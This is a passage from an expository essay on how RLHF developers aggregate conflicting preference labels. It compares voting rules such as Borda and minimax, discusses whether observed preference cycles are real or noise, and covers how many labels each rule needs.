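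Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fit a mixture of orderings instead. For each choice, their model draws one of several sets of Bradley-Terry scores at random. The choice then follows those scores, except for some chance that a coin flip decides it. Most of their data are choices by language models, but they also analysed people's answers to the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. They needed the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings to describe the human answers. One dataset of moral dilemmas is weak evidence about everyday prompts. The orderings also may not represent separate groups, since the same person could use different criteria for different choices.

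### What a second comparison reveals

A 50 to 50 vote could come from people who don't care or from two camps that care a great deal. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. If each person makes a second comparison that depends on the same issue, indifferent people will favor the same side both times about half the time, while people in the two camps will nearly always do so.

Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the full distribution of preferences, provided that benefits depend linearly on known features of the responses and some mild further conditions hold. Developers could then aim for average benefit, equality or any other measure of welfare. Other researchers get similar information by asking annotators to pick the best of three responses, or by recording how long they take to decide.

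The example with X shows that the conditions matter. If each person compares X with two other responses, X wins both comparisons for 31% of people, compared with 25% for a response on which nobody has a strong opinion. The difference shows that X divides people, but not which side feels strongly. In a mirror-image population, the 18.7% would get nothing from X and a benefit of 1 from every other response, while the rest would get 0.1 from X and nothing from the others. People's pairs of answers would follow the same patterns, but X would now be the worst response on average. A third comparison distinguishes the two populations, because X wins all three for 23% of people in the original and 19% in the mirror image.

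Collecting more comparisons from each person helps only if the method uses information about which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound on distortion still applies to the Bradley-Terry fit and Nash learning when people make several comparisons, because both methods use only the totals for each pair. Some developers already have this information but don't use it. For example, training a reward model on the pairs from one InstructGPT contractor's ranking as separate votes ignores that they came from the same person.

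### Different answers for different people

Developers sometimes know which groups a user belongs to, for instance from account settings. Brodkey and colleagues designed a version of Nash learning for this case, which trains one model to use different lotteries for different users and needs only one comparison from each person. For every group that the developers specify in advance, the model achieves the optimal distortion figure, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group, even if the groups overlap. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the penalty allows the model to choose it, their distortion approaches 1.

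In the coffee test, this method reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08. The choice of groups favoured the method, because Brodkey and colleagues chose them partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. If group membership is unrelated to taste, the method's guarantee is no better than that of ordinary Nash learning.

A model can also offer several responses and let the user choose, which doesn't require knowing anything about groups. Cai and Zheng (2026) prove in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that a model can offer a slate of k responses such that, against any one rival response, at least k/(k + 1) of users on average like something on the slate at least as much. That is two-thirds of users for two responses and three-quarters for three, and no method can guarantee more. In the running example, a slate of A and C contains the favourite of 80 of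 the 100 annotators.

Sampling repeatedly from a Nash-trained model doesn't provide this guarantee. If 51% of people have the same favourite, the model always produces it, so ten samples are no better than one for the other 49%. Cai and Zheng therefore train the model in a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to produce a response that people prefer to all the other players' responses. This rewards a model for serving people whom the other responses leave out. However, users have to read and compare several answers, which is reasonable when choosing a poem but tedious for a quick question.

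### Limits of serving groups separately

Keeping several rewards takes more data. In Brodkey and colleagues' bounds, reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as for the whole population. The problem is worse for individual users. Halpern and colleagues say that each person provides too little data to train a separate model, so personalisation methods usually describe each user as a mix of a few shared components, estimated from a handful of choices. These estimates will be least reliable for people with unusual preferences.

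Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may also narrow the information users receive and reinforce their existing views, and they report calls to limit it. The danger is greatest when annotators disagree about facts. If one group prefers a false answer about vaccines, serving that group's preferences would misinform it. Developers can't tell from a cycle whether people differ in taste or some of them are wrong, so they would have to judge which disagreements deserve separate answers.

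Most models will still need a default, because a new user has no history and someone who asks a voice assistant a question usually wants one answer rather than several. People within a group can also disagree, and their majorities can form cycles. Separate rewards can reduce how often developers have to overrule somebody, but developers still need a rule such as minimax, Borda or a lottery for the remaining disagreements.

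## Whether the observed cycles are real or noise

The choice between these rules matters more if majorities often form real cycles. Preference data can contain a cycle even when the population's majorities don't, and collecting more labels removes only some of these false cycles.

### Four ways to get a cycle

A cycle in the labels can have any of four sources:

- A true majority cycle: the annotators are consistent, but their rankings conflict, as in Condorcet's table.
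- Too few labels: the population has a clear order, but the few people who judged one of the pairs happened to favour the less popular response.
- Different annotators for different pairs: each result is right for the people who gave it, but the results describe different groups.
- Self-contradiction: individual annotators make choices that form a cycle, as Tversky's students did.

When different groups of annotators judge different pairs, the labels can form a false cycle that is easy to mistake for a real one because the majorities are large. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators are experienced programmers who rank three explanations of some code A over B over C, and the other 40 are beginners who rank C over A over B. If everyone judged every pair, A would beat B by 100 to 0 and C by 60 to 40, and B would beat C by 60 to 40, so there would be no cycle and A would be the Condorcet winner. But if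 only programmers compared B with C, and only beginners compared A with C, the labels would be unanimous for A over B, B over C and C over A.

More labels from the same people would only make this cycle look more certain. The cycle can appear even when the groups are only partly separated. If the right mix of people judges the other two pairs, beginners only need to be more than half of those comparing A with C. This could happen if a labelling company sends each batch of comparisons to whichever team is free. Assigning pairs at random, or having the same people judge every pair, prevents this separation.

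The 200% limit from Regenwetter and colleagues' work gives a partial check. If the same consistent people judge all three pairs, the three shares around a cycle can't add up to more than 200%. In the programming example they add up to 300%, so a true majority cycle can't explain them. In the running example they add up to 187% (80 + 52 + 55), which is within the limit. Passing this check doesn't prove that a cycle is real, because chance can also produce shares that add up to less than 200%.

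### How often chance alone produces a cycle

Suppose the population really prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and each observed majority is right with probability q, independently of the others. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. In one, only the result for A and C is wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q). In the other, only the result for A and C is right, which has probability q(1 − q)². Together they have probability

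q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

If each pairwise result independently matches the true preference with probability q, a triple with no real cycle will look cyclic with probability q(1 − q), which is 24% at q = 0.6 and 19% at q = 0.75. A dataset in which a fifth of all triples look cyclic might therefore contain no real cycles.

When each pair has several labels, q is the chance that most of them favour the more popular response. The table gives results for a 60 to 40 split of opinion on every pair, with each label from a different person. The last column is for a population with a real cycle. The labels show a cycle when all three results are right or all three are wrong, which has probability q³ + (1 − q)³.

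| Labels per pair | Chance that a majority is right (q) | A clear order looks cyclic | A real cycle looks cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% | 28% |
| 5 | 68% | 22% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 13% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 94% |

With one label per pair, a single triple of outputs is almost no evidence of whether the majority preferences form a cycle. Closely divided pairs need many more labels. If the true majorities form no cycle but opinion splits 55 to 45 on every pair, the labels for a triple still show a cycle 13% of the time with 101 labels per pair.

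It is hard to tell whether the cycle in the running example is real. If a different random annotator labels each pair, the labels form a cycle 27% of the time. If three annotators switched from B to C, the majorities would no longer form a cycle, but the labels would still form one 26% of the time. If the hundred annotators are only a sample of the users a developer cares about, the 52 to 48 majority for B over C could easily be due to chance. With a split that close, it takes about 2,400 labels to rule out a tie at the usual 95% confidence level.

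The formula overestimates how often single labels form a cycle when A beats C more clearly than it beats B, which is what one would normally expect A to do. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 90% prefer A to C. Single labels then form a cycle 11% of the time, not the 19% that the formula gives.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of q, the probability that a single label matches the majority view. Two annotators disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the rate of false cycles, q(1 − q). OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, single labels from different people like them would form false cycles in about 13.5% of triples, and majorities of five labels per pair would do so in about 3%.

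An agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreement is noise. Annotators would agree 73% of the time if they all shared one view and slipped 16% of the time, but also if 84% of them firmly held one view and 16% the other. Asking people to judge the same pair again some weeks later would separate these cases. They would agree with themselves only 73% of the time if the disagreement were all slips, but nearly always if it were all firm opinion. I searched for such relabelling rates among RLHF annotators and found none.

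### Why cycles become almost certain in theory

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue that cycles are almost unavoidable once there are enough responses. They prove that, without ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. When they simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the mixtures had a cycle.

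For larger sets, they prove that if at least three annotators rank n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple case shows why the probability rises so fast. Divide the responses into separate groups of three, and suppose three annotators rank everything at random. Each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the other groups. Thirty responses make ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

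Liu and colleagues prove the result under two sets of assumptions. In both, annotators rank all the responses without ties and independently of one another. In the simpler version, every ranking is equally likely. The more general version uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so no response becomes almost certain to beat or lose to another.

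Nash learning settles on a single response whenever there is a Condorcet winner, even if the other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is otherwise a mixture of responses. In the Luce model, the probability of a Condorcet winner slowly shrinks toward zero as the number of responses, n, grows. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators and closer to 1/n with larger panels. The probability still falls to zero even if a minority of the annotators have arbitrary preferences.

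The Luce version of the theorem is weaker evidence of real conflict than it first appears, because its cycles arise when a small panel provides too few labels. In that model, the probability that an annotator ranks A above B follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the weights as strengths, so majorities in the whole population can't form a cycle.

For example, if responses A, B and C have weights of 9, 6 and 4, then 60% of the population prefers A to B, 60% prefers B to C and 69% prefers A to C. A panel of three annotators who each rank all three responses produces a cycle about 4% of the time. If nine different people each made one of the nine comparisons, the figure would be 19%. The panel's rate is lower because no single annotator's ranking can contain a cycle. As more annotators join, the chance of a cycle falls toward zero. A developer who cares only about the panel's views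 could call these cycles real. But if the panel represents millions of users, a Bradley-Terry reward matches the population's preferences exactly in this model.

The other version, in which every ranking is equally likely, avoids this objection only by assuming that the population is evenly split on every pair. That is unrealistic for most prompts, since some responses are better than others.

Real opinions also have structure that both versions leave out. Suppose annotators care only about length, and each prefers whichever response is closer to their own ideal length. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of annotators and no ties, the favourite of the annotator with the median ideal length beats every other response, and there can be no cycle, however many responses the developers sample. If a second criterion such as tone also matters, cycles become possible again, but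 shared standards still make them rarer than they would be with random rankings.

The number of responses also matters. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine at a time, and a theorem about very large sets doesn't give a useful figure for sets that small. The theorem is more relevant to Nash learning, which compares everything the model could write.

### Cycles in elections

Cycles seem to be uncommon in actual elections. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) tests models of cyclic choice on real ballots, including some from County Meath and Dublin West in Ireland, and notes that large amounts of intransitivity are rare in pairwise competitions generally. But cycles do occur, and Liu and colleagues cite an example published in 2001.

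This is a reason to doubt that true majority cycles are common, but elections differ from RLHF. A typical election has a few candidates and thousands of voters, and each voter ranks the candidates on a single ballot, so too few labels and mismatched annotators create hardly any false cycles. RLHF has few annotators and an almost unlimited supply of possible responses, so it could have many more false cycles than elections do. It could perhaps have more real ones too, if responses differ in more ways than candidates do.

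### Cycles among models in Chatbot Arena

Some of the best-known human preference data come from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) counts 393 cyclic triples among the site's models. The test statistic reported with that count fits 57 models, which would form 29,260 triples, so about 1.3% would be cyclic. If a coin flip decided the winner of each pair, about 7,300 triples would be cyclic.

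The paper uses a test from 1940 that compares the number of cycles with the number expected from random choices. The test shows convincingly that the votes aren't random, but it doesn't show that any of the 393 cycles is real. If the models had a true order and 98.6% of the observed majorities agreed with it, the q(1 − q) formula would predict about as many cycles. In practice, the errors would be concentrated among models of similar strength, where a few votes can decide the majority.

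Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked seven sets of win rates between models for writing text, making images or video, and other tasks, and found cycles in four. One of the four covers eight image models. Only one of its 56 triples is clearly cyclic, with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. Distinguishing 51% from a tie would take about 9,600 votes, and the paper lists win rates without vote counts. For three of the seven sets, Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison per pair of models, so some of those win rates may be based on very few votes.

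All seven sets had a Condorcet winner. The cycles were among lower-ranked models, so they wouldn't change which model minimax or the maximal lottery picks.

Even a well-established cycle among models wouldn't show that people's preferences between responses to a single prompt form a cycle. Suppose all annotators agree on every prompt. On coding prompts they rank model X first, then Y, then Z. On poems the order is Y, Z, X, and on mathematics it is Z, X, Y. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. The three kinds of prompt correspond to the three voters in Condorcet's example. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) uses the same analogy, treating each task as a voter that ranks AI systems.

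*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the same idea to measures of performance such as accuracy, running time and output length. It reports at least one cycle among models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The search had many chances to find one, because it covered every group of three measures out of six and, for each group, every triple of models. Even ten models would give 20 groups and 120 triples, or 2,400 combinations per subject. If the measures ranked models at random, about one in 18 of these combinations would form a cycle. The search ignored near-ties, so many of the reported cycles may reflect real conflicts between speed, length and accuracy, but they don't show how often people disagree in this way.

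### Human and AI judgments of answers to one question

Data on single prompts are closer to what a reward model learns from. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, but the dataset can't show how often people's majorities form cycles. At least 95% of it comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Scores are numbers, so preferences inferred from them can't form a cycle. The cycle rates that Jahan and colleagues report are for language models used as judges to choose between two responses.

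A cycle in a single AI judge's preferences can't be a majority cycle, so it must come from random variation or self-contradiction. Such cycles still matter for training because language models now supply many of the labels.

Jahan and colleagues took triples in which a judge's first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and then checked the remaining pair. This method has a higher baseline than counting cycles among all triples, because coin flips would contradict half of all chains but make only a quarter of all triples cyclic. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges four responses per prompt and counted every set that contained a cycle. Each set has four triples, so this count also has a higher baseline. The last column assumes a true order and independent errors.

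| AI judge | What the rate counts | Rate | Rate if each judgment were right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chains | 4.7% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Chains | 12.2% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chains | 15.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sets of four | 5.0% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sets of four | 8.2% | 49% |

These rates are far lower than we would expect from the judges' accuracy. In Jahan and colleagues' data, GPT-4o matched the human choice only 69% of the time but rarely contradicted itself, so its disagreements with people must be mostly systematic. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will often be wrong but will never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate is poor evidence that the labels are good.

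Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume in their model that cycles are random error, but they did not measure whether this is true. Their results show that the rate of cycles depends heavily on the judge's instructions. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, different instructions produced cycles in 2.3% to 6.7% of sets. The instructions that produced the fewest cycles also had the lowest accuracy, 77% compared with 86% for those that produced the most. They explain that cautious instructions lead the judge to declare more ties, which leaves fewer results that could form a cycle.

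Some of the cycles may arise because judges are pushed to choose between equally good responses. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four AI judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. When scoring the responses separately, the judges gave both the same score about 85% to 93% of the time, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. If a judge chooses at random between equally good responses, a quarter of triples will look cyclic.

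Tripathi and colleagues also found that style could change a judge's verdict. When they rewrote the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons, compared with 9% when responses were scored separately. Some cycles could therefore be real self-contradictions of the kind Tversky described, with style deciding some comparisons and content deciding others. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the researchers found intransitive choices in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

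*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which compares 20 models using an AI judge, provides the clearest evidence that some cycles are noise. In the standard setup, the judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and none of the 1,140 triples of models was cyclic. Cycles appeared when the researchers used a single judgment in a random order. The models and the judge were the same, so those cycles came from taking fewer measurements. The judge was also less consistent when comparing models of similar quality, as expected if the cycles were noise.

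### What a direct measurement would need

A search found no direct measurement of majority cycles in people's preferences between responses to the same prompt. The usual ways of collecting preferences would hide such cycles, because neither one contractor's ranking nor a comparison of just two responses can contain one. Some researchers have deliberately built cyclic datasets, but those test whether a method can learn a cycle, not whether people's preferences contain one.

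The OpenAssistant dataset could support a rough count of majority cycles, because several volunteers ranked the same replies. Each volunteer ranked every reply in a set, so cycles could not come from different people judging different pairs or from one person's inconsistent choices. Small panels would still produce some cycles by chance. If three volunteers ranked three equally good replies at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle in 5.6% of sets, so a similar rate in the data would not be evidence of real cycles.

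A more convincing study would have many annotators judge all three pairs for each prompt and repeat some of their judgments later. The number of annotators needed depends on the size of the weakest majority in the cycle, which can't exceed two-thirds because of the 200% limit. Ruling out a tie takes about 35 annotators if that majority is two-thirds, about 380 if it is 55%, and about 2,400 if it is 52%. A study of 100 prompts with 400 annotators each would need 120,000 comparisons, less than a tenth of the number in LFQA-HP-1M.

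Until someone runs such a study, a developer who finds a cycle in sparse labels should presume that it is noise, especially if one of its majorities is narrow. The cheapest way to check is to collect more labels for the pair with the narrowest majority, from the same mix of people who judged the other two pairs.

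## Which rule finds the best response when labels are noisy

If a cycle in the labels is only noise, the responses have a true order, and the developer wants the one at the top. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, treat votes as error-prone estimates of which options are better, rather than as expressions of taste. This view suits questions such as which of three answers about a tax deadline is most accurate. A rule is then good if it usually finds the best response, whether or not it follows the majorities.

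### Young's 60 voters

Condorcet held the same view. In his model, voters compare options two at a time and get each comparison right with the same probability p, which is above one half. One can then calculate from the votes how likely each option is to be the best.

Peyton Young took up this idea in a 1988 paper, *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. In one of Young's examples, 60 voters prefer b to a by 37 to 23, c to a by 31 to 29, and c to b by 31 to 29. Because c beats both others, it is the Condorcet winner and minimax picks it. But b gets the most votes across the pairwise comparisons, with 66 against 62 for c and 52 for a, so the Borda rule picks b.

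The table shows how many of the 180 pairwise votes agree with each of the six possible true orders. If all six orders were equally likely before the vote, each extra vote that agrees with an order multiplies its probability by p/(1 − p).

| Best option | Better-supported order | Votes in agreement | Other order | Votes in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | c, b, a | 99 | c, a, b | 85 |
| b | b, c, a | 97 | b, a, c | 95 |
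| a | a, c, b | 83 | a, b, c | 81 |

If voters are right 90% of the time, each extra vote that agrees with an order makes that order nine times as likely. The order c, b, a is then 81 times as likely as its nearest rival, so c is almost certainly the best option. If voters are right only 51% of the time, each extra vote makes an order just 4% more likely, so both orders that start with an option matter to its chance of being best. The two orders that start with b agree with 192 votes in total, and the two that start with c agree with 184, so b is more likely to be the best. The most likely best option changes from b to c when accuracy rises above about 55.6%.

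This calculation gives the Borda rule because each row total counts the top option's votes against its two rivals twice and then adds the 60 votes cast between those rivals. Every row adds the same 60, so the totals differ only because of the votes for the top option.

### Corrections to Young's result

Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, proved the part of this result that covers noisy labels for any number of options. When accuracy is close enough to 50%, the option most likely to be the best is always a Borda winner. This holds for independent comparisons, complete rankings, and voters whose own answers form cycles. How close accuracy must be depends on the amount of data. With three options and ten labels per pair, the proof covers only accuracies within a billionth of 50%, although the true range can be much wider,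 as Young's example shows.

In Young's example, the minimax winner is also the best guess when voters are accurate, but this is not true in general. Procaccia and colleagues showed that as accuracy approaches 100%, the option most likely to be best is one at the top of a Kemeny ranking, the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes.

Elkind and Shah (2014), in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call Young's analysis of the winner flawed. Young meant the true preferences to form a ranking, but his calculations seem to allow them to contain a cycle. Elkind and Shah develop this second model, which they think suits options that differ in several qualities. In it, the best option is one that truly beats every other. As accuracy approaches 100%, the right choice is the option whose defeats have the smallest total margin. Nicolaus Tideman proposed both this rule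 and ranked pairs, which is a different rule.

In a three-way cycle, the sum of defeats picks the same response as minimax and Kemeny. With four responses, the three rules can disagree. In the earlier example with 300 annotators, A, B and C beat each other in a cycle by 200 to 100, and D loses to all three by 153 to 147. Minimax and the sum of defeats both pick D. The sum of defeats picks it because D's three losing margins total 18 votes, while each other response loses once by 100. Kemeny does not pick D, because the order A, B, C, D agrees with 959 votes and the best order with D on top agrees with 941.

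If the majorities in that cycle were only 155 to 145, the sum of defeats would also reject D, whose defeats would total 18 votes against 10 for each response in the cycle, but minimax would still pick it. So the statistical argument for minimax is sound for three responses but doesn't extend to larger sets.

### One table, two kinds of error

Elkind and Shah give a simple formula for their model. Let φ = (1 − p)/p, and let n(x, y) be the number of labels that favour x over y. For each response x, multiply together the terms

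1 + φ^(n(x, y) − n(y, x))

for every rival y. The response with the smallest product is the most likely to be the best. With three responses, this gives the same answer as Condorcet's model, because the two orders that start with A are also the only two ways for A to beat both of its rivals.

In the running example, A beats B by 80 to 20, B beats C by 52 to 48, and C beats A by 55 to 45. If each figure comes from 100 independent labels, the products for A and C are

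A: (1 + φ^60)(1 + φ^−10)

C: (1 + φ^10)(1 + φ^−4).

A's product is smaller when accuracy is just above 50%, and C's is smaller from about 52% upward. B is never the best choice. The threshold depends heavily on the number of labels, as the table shows for fixed percentages.

| Labels per pair | Accuracy above which C is the better guess |
|---|---|
| 10 | 71% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 100 | 52% |

C's 10-point majority over A is a lead of ten votes if there are 100 labels, but only one vote if there are ten. A one-vote lead is weak evidence unless annotators are rarely wrong, so the Borda choice is the better guess when labels are few and unreliable.

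A developer who doesn't know the accuracy can use what Elkind and Shah call an agnostic rule, which returns every response that is the best guess at some level of accuracy. Here it would return A and C. In their simulations, with five or seven options and five or seven voters, the rule returned a single option more than 80% of the time at every noise level. So if labels come from a true order with a constant error rate, the developer often doesn't need to know the accuracy.

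The best-supported order (C, A, B) agrees with 183 of the 300 labels, or 61%, which is some evidence of how accurate the annotators are. If they are right 61% of the time, the probability that C is the best response is about 93%.

But that figure depends on a model that fits the data badly. If annotators were right 61% of the time on every pair, each pair should split about 61 to 39, give or take five. Instead, one pair splits 80 to 20 and another splits 52 to 48 in the wrong direction. Under that model, chance would produce results this uneven less than once in 100,000 tries.

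The Bradley-Terry model assumes, more naturally, that people make fewer mistakes when one response is much better than the other. With equal numbers of labels for every pair, it ranks the Borda winner, A, first. If all scores are equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is better than C is about 96%, whereas the other model of error favors C with 93% probability.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit these labels much better. It misses every majority by 12.5 points, when chance errors should rarely exceed six. It fits poorly because it requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if C is better than A, and A is better than B, annotators must prefer C to B at least as often as they prefer C to A or A to B. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) criticises this requirement as often unrealistic and proposes a method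 that needs only the weak version, in which annotators prefer the better response at least half the time.

The strong version can fail when some responses are similar. Suppose B is a copy of A with one wrong number. Most annotators will spot the difference and choose A. C is a completely different answer that is hard to compare with either, so its contests with A and B are both nearly even. C could still be slightly better than both.

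Under the weak version, each pair can have its own error rate. If C is the best response, B's 52 to 48 win over C must be a fluke, and if A is the best, C's 55 to 45 win over A must be one. When we choose the error rates that best fit the labels under each hypothesis, the labels are 1.5 times as likely if C is the best as if A is. With three responses and equal numbers of labels, this comparison always favours the minimax winner, but here the evidence is much too weak to settle the choice.

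### Collecting the labels again

A good rule should also give the same answer if developers repeat the labelling. Suppose the percentages in the running example are the true values for a large population, and developers collect 100 new independent labels for each pair. By a normal approximation, the winner from the new labels differs from the same rule's population winner about 37% of the time for minimax and about 3% of the time for Borda. With 1,000 labels per pair, the minimax winner still differs 9% of the time, and the Borda winner almost never does.

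Minimax is unstable here because it picks C over A by comparing a 4-point defeat with a 10-point defeat. With 100 labels, each margin has a standard error of about 10 points. The Borda rule also uses A's large victory over B, which gives A a comfortable lead in total support.

The next table shows how many labels per pair are needed to get various results right 95% of the time.

| Result | Labels per pair |
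|---|---|
| A beats B (80% to 20%) | 7 |
| A has more total support than C | about 80 |
| C beats A (55% to 45%) | about 270 |
| C's worst defeat is smaller than A's | about 1,500 |
| B beats C (52% to 48%) | about 1,700 |

(The last figure is lower than the 2,400 given earlier for the same split because it allows a 5% error in one direction, whereas a standard 95% test for a tie divides that 5% between two directions.)

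Minimax is sometimes steadier than Borda. In the colours example, three people in five prefer blue to each of the other colours, and everyone prefers red to green. With 100 new labels per pair, the minimax winner would change about 2% of the time and the Borda winner about 3%. Under either rule, the winner is more likely to change when its lead is narrow, and in the running example the minimax winner has a narrow lead.

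Condorcet consistency doesn't solve this problem, because it only guarantees that a rule picks the Condorcet winner in the labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner in the population. If the percentages in Young's example described a whole population, c would be the Condorcet winner. But c would beat both rivals in only about 30% of new samples of 60 independent labels per pair.

Minimax does particularly badly with one label per pair. Every defeat is then unanimous, so minimax gives a response that lost once the same score as one that lost every time. Suppose there are ten responses with a true order, and each label is right 75% of the time. One response wins all nine of its comparisons in only about 11% of cases. In the other 89%, minimax leaves all ten tied, while Borda can still rank them by their number of wins.

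Procaccia and colleagues compared the rules in simulations of Condorcet's model. With ten options, ten voters and 55% accuracy, Borda found the best option far more often than minimax, Copeland or Kemeny did, and almost as often as the best possible method. At 60%, its advantage was smaller because most of the rules did well. The result was similar when the simulated voters made independent comparisons instead of giving complete rankings.

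These simulations are good evidence for Borda when labels are scarce and poor. But they assume voters are as likely to confuse the best option with the worst as with the second best. This assumption helps Borda in one way, by making every comparison equally informative about the best option. If real annotators find some pairs much harder to compare than others, as in the example of the copy with a wrong number, the simulations provide little evidence about which rule would do better.

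### Can minimax be a maximum-likelihood estimate?

Conitzer and Sandholm ask, more generally, whether some model of error would justify a given voting rule. They require the voters' errors to be independent and to follow the same distribution once the best option is fixed.

Borda passes this test. Suppose each voter is twice as likely to put the best option in first place as in second, and twice as likely to put it in second as in third. With three options, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. The likelihood that an option is the best then doubles with each Borda point it receives, so the option with the most points is the best guess.

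The same construction works for every rule that awards points by position, including plurality, so passing the test is only a modest reason to choose a rule. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable these models of error are.

Minimax, Copeland and ranked pairs all fail. The proof uses the fact that the likelihood of two groups' combined votes is the product of the likelihoods for each group. If C is the best guess from each group's votes separately, it must therefore also be the best guess from all the votes together. Minimax can violate this even with three responses, as in the following example.

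| | First 100 annotators | Second 100 annotators | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 41–59 | 101–99 |
| B against C | 55–45 | 47–53 | 102–98 |
| C against A | 56–44 | 48–52 | 104–96 |
| Minimax winner | C | C | B |

The two groups' cycles run in opposite directions, so most of their majorities cancel out. In the combined data, B loses to A by only 2 votes, the smallest defeat of the three.

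Condorcet's own model also does this, even though it looks like a serious fault. If annotators are right 60% of the time, the response most likely to be best under the model is C given either group's votes alone, and B given both groups' votes together. The first group's votes best fit the order C, A, B, and the second group's best fit C, B, A. Both orders put C first, but they can't both be true, and the combined votes fit B, C, A better than either.

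Conitzer and Sandholm's test excludes this kind of reasoning because it requires voters' errors to be independent once the best option is fixed. In Condorcet's model, the errors are independent only once the whole order is fixed. So their theorem rules out a simple statistical justification for minimax, but it doesn't show that minimax is a bad guess in a three-way cycle. They also point out that without the independence requirement, one could find a model to justify any rule.

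### How many labels each rule needs

Several results describe how the amount of data must grow with the number of responses. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, ask how many complete rankings a pollster must sample for the winner in the sample to match the winner in the whole electorate. The answer depends on the margin of victory ε, which is the smallest share of voters who would have to change their rankings to change the winner. For both Borda and minimax, a sufficient number is proportional to

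log(m/δ) / ε²,

where m is the number of options and δ is the acceptable chance of error. Their bound for Copeland is larger, with the cube of the logarithm. They also prove that no Condorcet-consistent rule can avoid the growth with log m.

By this measure, minimax seems to need no more data than Borda when both have the same margin of victory, but the margin is different for each rule. If the running example describes a large population, 5.5% of people would have to change their rankings to change the Borda winner, and only 1.5% to change the minimax winner. The formula divides by the square of the margin, ε², so minimax needs about 13 times as many rankings as Borda in this example.

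*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives the constants for these bounds. For a 5% chance of error, the bounds are about 7,100 rankings for Borda and 96,000 for minimax. Both are far higher than the running example requires, because the bounds have to hold for every possible electorate.

The margin of victory also measures how well a rule withstands careless or dishonest annotators. In the running example, if 2% of annotators gave the most damaging rankings possible, they could change the minimax winner but not the Borda winner. Liu and Moitra (2021) warn in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* that a maximum-likelihood estimate can also be badly corrupted, even by a single outlying vote. Their alternative tolerates arbitrary votes from almost 10% of voters. However, it needs complete rankings, and the number of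 voters must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of options, so it would be hard to use with ordinary RLHF labels.

*Rank Centrality* (2012) reports that if the Bradley-Terry model is true, maximum-likelihood fitting needs close to the smallest possible number of comparisons to estimate the scores.

Borda scores can also be estimated with few comparisons when the Bradley-Terry model is false. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) studies a method that counts each item's wins against random opponents and stops comparing items once their scores are clearly different. The method needs close to the smallest possible number of comparisons to rank items by Borda score, whatever the pattern of preferences.

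Some evidence points the other way for large sets of options. *Who is in Your Top Three* (2019) describes a 2013 result by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah about voters who give complete rankings with Condorcet's kind of error. For one class of rules, the number of voters needed to recover the whole true order grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. The class excludes Borda and every other rule that awards points by position. But recovering the whole order is harder than finding the best response, and RLHF annotators rarely rank a large set completely.

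### When more labels don't help

The efficiency results for Borda all show that developers need relatively few labels to find the response with the highest average support, but that response may not be the best one.

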